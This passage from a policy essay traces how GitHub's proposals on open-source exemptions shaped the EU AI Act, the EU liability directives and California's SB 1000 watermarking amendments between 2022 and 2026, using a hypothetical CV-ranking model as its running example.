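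Waiting for more evidence was reasonable in 2024, but it has become riskier as open models approach the strongest closed ones, because nobody can withdraw an open model after discovering that it is dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore includes two measures for developers to take before release: filtering the training data, and testing how dangerous the model becomes when deliberately retrained for harm. GitHub saw too little evidence for restrictions and preferred resilience, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence so far on how well resilience measures work either.

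The case for duties before release applies to only a few developers, and doesn't justify burdening developers of code libraries or small models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models near the frontier. In its filing, GitHub did not wholly oppose limits on release. It asked US standards bodies to state which capabilities might weigh against open release, and suggested that developers of radically new kinds of model consider releasing them in stages.

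### What GitHub and Microsoft stand to gain

GitHub's business depends on people sharing code, and its proposals would spare both those people and GitHub itself from the duties. When it told the NTIA that services that make models easy to run deserved scrutiny, it also said that it did not make open models directly usable. The scrutiny it proposed would thus have covered Hugging Face's ready-to-run models but not GitHub's own service at the time.

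GitHub's owner, Microsoft, also profits from open models. In July 2026 both companies signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had joined by early August. The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urges lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions. Microsoft earns money when customers run models on Azure, its cloud service, and a wider choice of models gives them less reason to go elsewhere. Microsoft also saves money by relying less on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it is replacing with its own in GitHub Copilot, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*.

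GitHub's proposal conflicts with some of the two companies' own interests, because it puts duties on sellers of finished AI products and both companies sell them. Cihon acknowledged this in the 2023 interview, saying that GitHub, as a company building AI applications, was committed to complying with the law.

GitHub's commercial interest is a reason to check some of its claims more closely than others. Its warning that contributors will leave needs the most checking, because outsiders cannot easily verify it and GitHub gains if lawmakers believe it. The scope of an exemption needs checking too, since arguments about students and hobbyists could end up protecting a model that Microsoft releases. But nobody has to trust GitHub to see that a firm selling a hiring tool chose to use a model for hiring.

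## How GitHub's position and the law developed from 2022 to 2026

GitHub first asked lawmakers to exempt open-source developers from the AI Act. By July 2023 it accepted some duties for developers who release foundation models. The final Act matches GitHub's view that a model is not an AI system, but it still regulates general-purpose models under separate rules.

### From an exemption to graduated duties

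The fifth recommendation in GitHub's October 2022 paper was a general exemption for open source. GitHub built on a text from the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, under which the Act would not apply to an open-source AI system until someone put it into service or supplied it for payment. Payment included charging for technical support or for online access to the system. Whoever put the system into service would take over the provider's obligations.

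GitHub endorsed two further changes, which it credited to wording considered by Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament. One would apply the Act to open-source systems supplied for high-risk uses, even free of charge. The other would relieve the original developers of any duty to help a company that sold a product based on their work.

GitHub did not want the exemption to cover finished products, because that would give companies a "perverse incentive" to publish a system's code just to escape the Act. GitHub cited as precedents the drafts of two other EU laws, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products and the Product Liability Directive on compensation for defective ones. Both drafts excluded open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

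Dohmke put the demand more simply in Brussels in February 2023, saying that open-source developers "should be exempt from the AI Act" and that the burden should fall on "entities shipping products", according to the text GitHub published. He called open source a community of people, many of them volunteers or academics with no compliance department. His main example, the image generator Stable Diffusion, did not fit this description well. University researchers in Munich had released it with support from a non-profit and two companies, after training that cost more than €500,000. Models of this kind soon became the main obstacle to the exemption he wanted.

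The Parliament adopted its text in June 2023. The following month, GitHub and its partners analysed it in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, the coalition paper. For ordinary components, the Parliament had accepted most of what GitHub wanted. Developing components together or posting them in a public repository would not count as placing them on the market, and their developers would not have to help companies that used them. But the article containing the exemption excluded foundation models in its last sentence, and another article gave the developers of those models new duties.

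McKinley responded in *Fortune* on 17 July. She urged lawmakers to keep the exemption for components, under which the companies that build them into products would be responsible for compliance. For foundation models, she asked only for duties that matched the risk and that developers could carry out in practice, not for the same exemption.

The coalition explained why volunteers could not carry out several of the duties the Parliament proposed. A quality management system requires a finished product, and independent auditors are expensive. A project that trains its model on someone else's computers cannot accurately measure the resources they consume. Developers would also have to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

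The coalition therefore proposed two levels of duty. All foundation models on the market or in service would need a risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. Heavier duties, such as the quality management system, would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold set by a new AI Office. The proposal was not entirely consistent, because it kept the risk assessment clause for every model even though that clause also required outside experts.

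In October 2022, GitHub wanted to delete the clause that extended general-purpose duties to pre-trained models. The launch of ChatGPT probably explains much of the change in GitHub's position. OpenAI launched it a week before the Council adopted its own position in December 2022, and McKinley thought it reasonable for lawmakers to respond to generative AI. After the launch, a full exemption for the models behind such products would have been hard to win.

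### What the final Act gave open-source developers

Lawmakers accepted GitHub's basic distinction in the Act's preamble. Under recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. GitHub had asked for a similar statement in its first recommendation. But the same recital lists direct download among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market, so its developer can have duties as soon as the model is available to download, before anyone builds a system with it.

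Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the transparency rules or serve a banned purpose. This resembles the exemption GitHub sought in 2022, but it has little practical effect because, as Osborne points out, the remaining systems pose minimal or no risk and the Act would impose no obligations on them anyway.

The exemption for suppliers of components is more useful. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers who publish their tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

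Article 53(2) exempts developers of open general-purpose models from having to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. They must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if they charge for the model.

An open licence does not reduce a developer's duties for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI counted 25 models above that threshold by February 2025. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The last duty does not suit open models well, since anyone may download the weights without stealing them.

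| What the coalition asked for in July 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| A definition of "AI component" | The preamble defines components as the software and data of an AI system, including models |
| Confirmation that posting components in a public repository does not trigger duties | Posting is not in itself "monetisation", but a download can place a general-purpose model on the market |
| An AI Office that works with the open-source community | The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and an advisory forum gives outside experts a say |
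| Freedom to test research systems in real conditions, including through public demos | Tests of high-risk systems may last six months, with one extension, an approved plan and the participants' consent |
| Two levels of duty for foundation models | Two levels, with relief for open models only at the lower one |

The coalition had offered technical documentation and a risk assessment for every foundation model, but the Act requires neither from open general-purpose models below the threshold. The coalition got less than it had asked for on research, because a public demo that strangers can try at any time could hardly meet the conditions for testing a high-risk system. GitHub also failed to get a general exemption for code-hosting platforms, although the Act leaves the EU's safe-harbour rules for hosts in place.

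### The CV-ranking model under the final Act

The volunteer who trains a model to score CVs and publishes only the weights has no duties under the Act, because the weights are not an AI system and a model built for one task is not a general-purpose model. The software firm cannot demand a written agreement either, because the volunteer published the weights under an open-source licence. Lawmakers only encourage such developers to publish model cards and similar documentation.

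The software firm has the duties of a provider and the employer has those of a deployer, as GitHub wanted in 2022. The European Commission explains the two roles with almost the same example, a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it. The employer must supervise the tool and tell applicants that it is being used. A rejected applicant can request an explanation if the decision had legal effects.

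If the volunteer adds the one-command script, the open-source exemption may no longer apply, because it does not cover high-risk systems. The volunteer could then have to complete a conformity assessment and register the system in the EU database.

The Act is also less clear if the firm builds its product on an open general-purpose model. Article 53(2) exempts the model's developer from giving the firm documentation. But Article 25(4) excludes general-purpose models from its open-source exemption, so the firm might still be entitled to a written agreement with the developer. A developer whose model has thousands of anonymous downloads could not negotiate such an agreement with each user.

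### Guidelines, enforcement and delay

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model counts if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A model whose licence permits only research or non-commercial use does not qualify for the open-source exemption.

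This threshold removed much of the coalition's worry about research groups. Training each model in EleutherAI's later study of filtered training data took about 2 × 10²² operations, well below the threshold, assuming roughly six operations per weight per token. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but a volunteer project of this size can reasonably assume that it has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

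Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission about its developer.

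The rules for high-risk systems, on which GitHub's argument relies most, face delays. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for systems used in areas such as hiring. European standards bodies were supposed to supply detailed technical standards a year earlier but missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the starting date to when standards or other guidance were ready. The Parliament preferred fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws. It adopted this position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and opened negotiations with the Council.

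Under the Parliament's dates, the Commission could fine the developer of a general-purpose model 16 months before the CV-ranking firm had to meet the high-risk requirements. GitHub had wanted regulation to rely mainly on the firm's duties, so delaying those duties weakens its proposal, even though no one intended the delay as a decision about open source.

The Parliament also wanted to extend duties under Article 25 to providers of general-purpose models. The AI Standards Lab, which analysed the negotiations, supported this as long as it excluded providers who clearly ruled out high-risk uses. GitHub had opposed duties on general-purpose suppliers in 2022, when the Council's draft already contained a similar exclusion.

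### The two liability directives

In its 2022 paper, GitHub argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive made separate duties for general-purpose models unnecessary. People harmed by an AI system often cannot prove how negligence led to a particular output. Under the proposal, a court could presume that link if proving it would be excessively difficult. GitHub expected this to make companies choose well-documented models, since a company that could not explain its product would be more likely to lose in court. Developers would then have a commercial reason to document their models, even without a legal duty.

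The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Lawmakers had already exempted most open general-purpose models from documentation duties, and the withdrawal removed GitHub's substitute for those duties. A company can still refuse to use an undocumented model, but it has less legal reason to do so.

The Product Liability Directive became law in October 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and keeps the exclusion for open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product and a defect in it causes harm, the manufacturer is liable, not the volunteer who wrote it.

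That is almost exactly GitHub's principle, but it would not help the rejected job applicant, because the directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. It covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination law, without any presumption about how the software caused the result.

The Cyber Resilience Act, GitHub's other precedent, also largely excludes non-commercial open source. Slater notes that it adds lighter, tailored duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that support such projects without selling them as products. The Act therefore regulates stewards without treating them as manufacturers.

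### The dispute over California's AI Transparency Act

In 2026 GitHub used the same reasoning against part of a Californian law on labelling AI-generated images, video and audio. The law requires makers of generative systems to embed a machine-readable mark identifying the system. Someone who downloads a model can remove the software that adds the mark. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required a provider that learned a licensee had done this to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

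Senator Josh Becker's amending bill, SB 1000, shortened the deadline to 72 hours. It limited the duty to licensees the provider could identify and stated that providers need not monitor what licensees do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded no opposition to the bill in *SB 1000* (2026), its analysis for a hearing on 16 June.

A week later GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a maker of image models, in asking for changes. They objected that open-source licences are permanent so that people can build on a work without fear of losing it. They also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already covered developers who modify and deploy a system. As an alternative, they pointed to the EU's code of practice on labelling AI content, which lets developers of open models inform users through their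 documentation.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, rejected the objection. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) argued that none of the widely used systems was truly open source and that GitHub had not named one the law would harm. He added that permissive licences let a distributor impose extra terms. The GPL requires anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. It ends if a user breaks it, and it forbids distribution by anyone who cannot obey both the licence and other legal obligations.

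Kühn's first point depends on a strict definition of open source. Black Forest Labs has published the weights of an image model, FLUX.1 schnell, under the permissive Apache licence, which does not let the company revoke the licence if a user removes a watermark. The company could add a term allowing this to a future release, but that release would lack the permanence GitHub was defending. Kühn's reading of the GPL may be legally correct, but if everyone in the chain had to stop distributing a model, the disruption would be much like what the coalition feared.

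But the revocation duty would have affected few people who publish weights openly. A developer whose model anyone can download usually does not know who has modified it, and the bill did not require the developer to find out. The commentary *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* (2026) makes this point and identifies two larger problems for open models. The bill removed the threshold of one million monthly users, which had limited the law to big services. And from 1 January 2027, hosting platforms must not knowingly offer generative systems that fail to add the required marks. The definition of a hosting platform includes websites that offer source code or weights for download, so it would cover GitHub.

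SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rules may now either end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report to the provider. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

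The August draft still required termination, so lawmakers added the choice late. The choice removed the conflict with permanent licences that GitHub had complained about, though the timing alone does not prove that the coalition caused the change. The duty to notify is more demanding than the EU approach GitHub recommended, because a general warning in the documentation is not enough once the provider knows of a violation.

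Lawmakers did not restore the user threshold. An individual who publishes an image generator that people in California can use may therefore have to build in the marks, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool for checking them. Small developers may use someone else's tool, which makes the duty to offer one much easier to meet. The duty to build in the marks still falls on the person who made the system, even if another company later turns it into a product.
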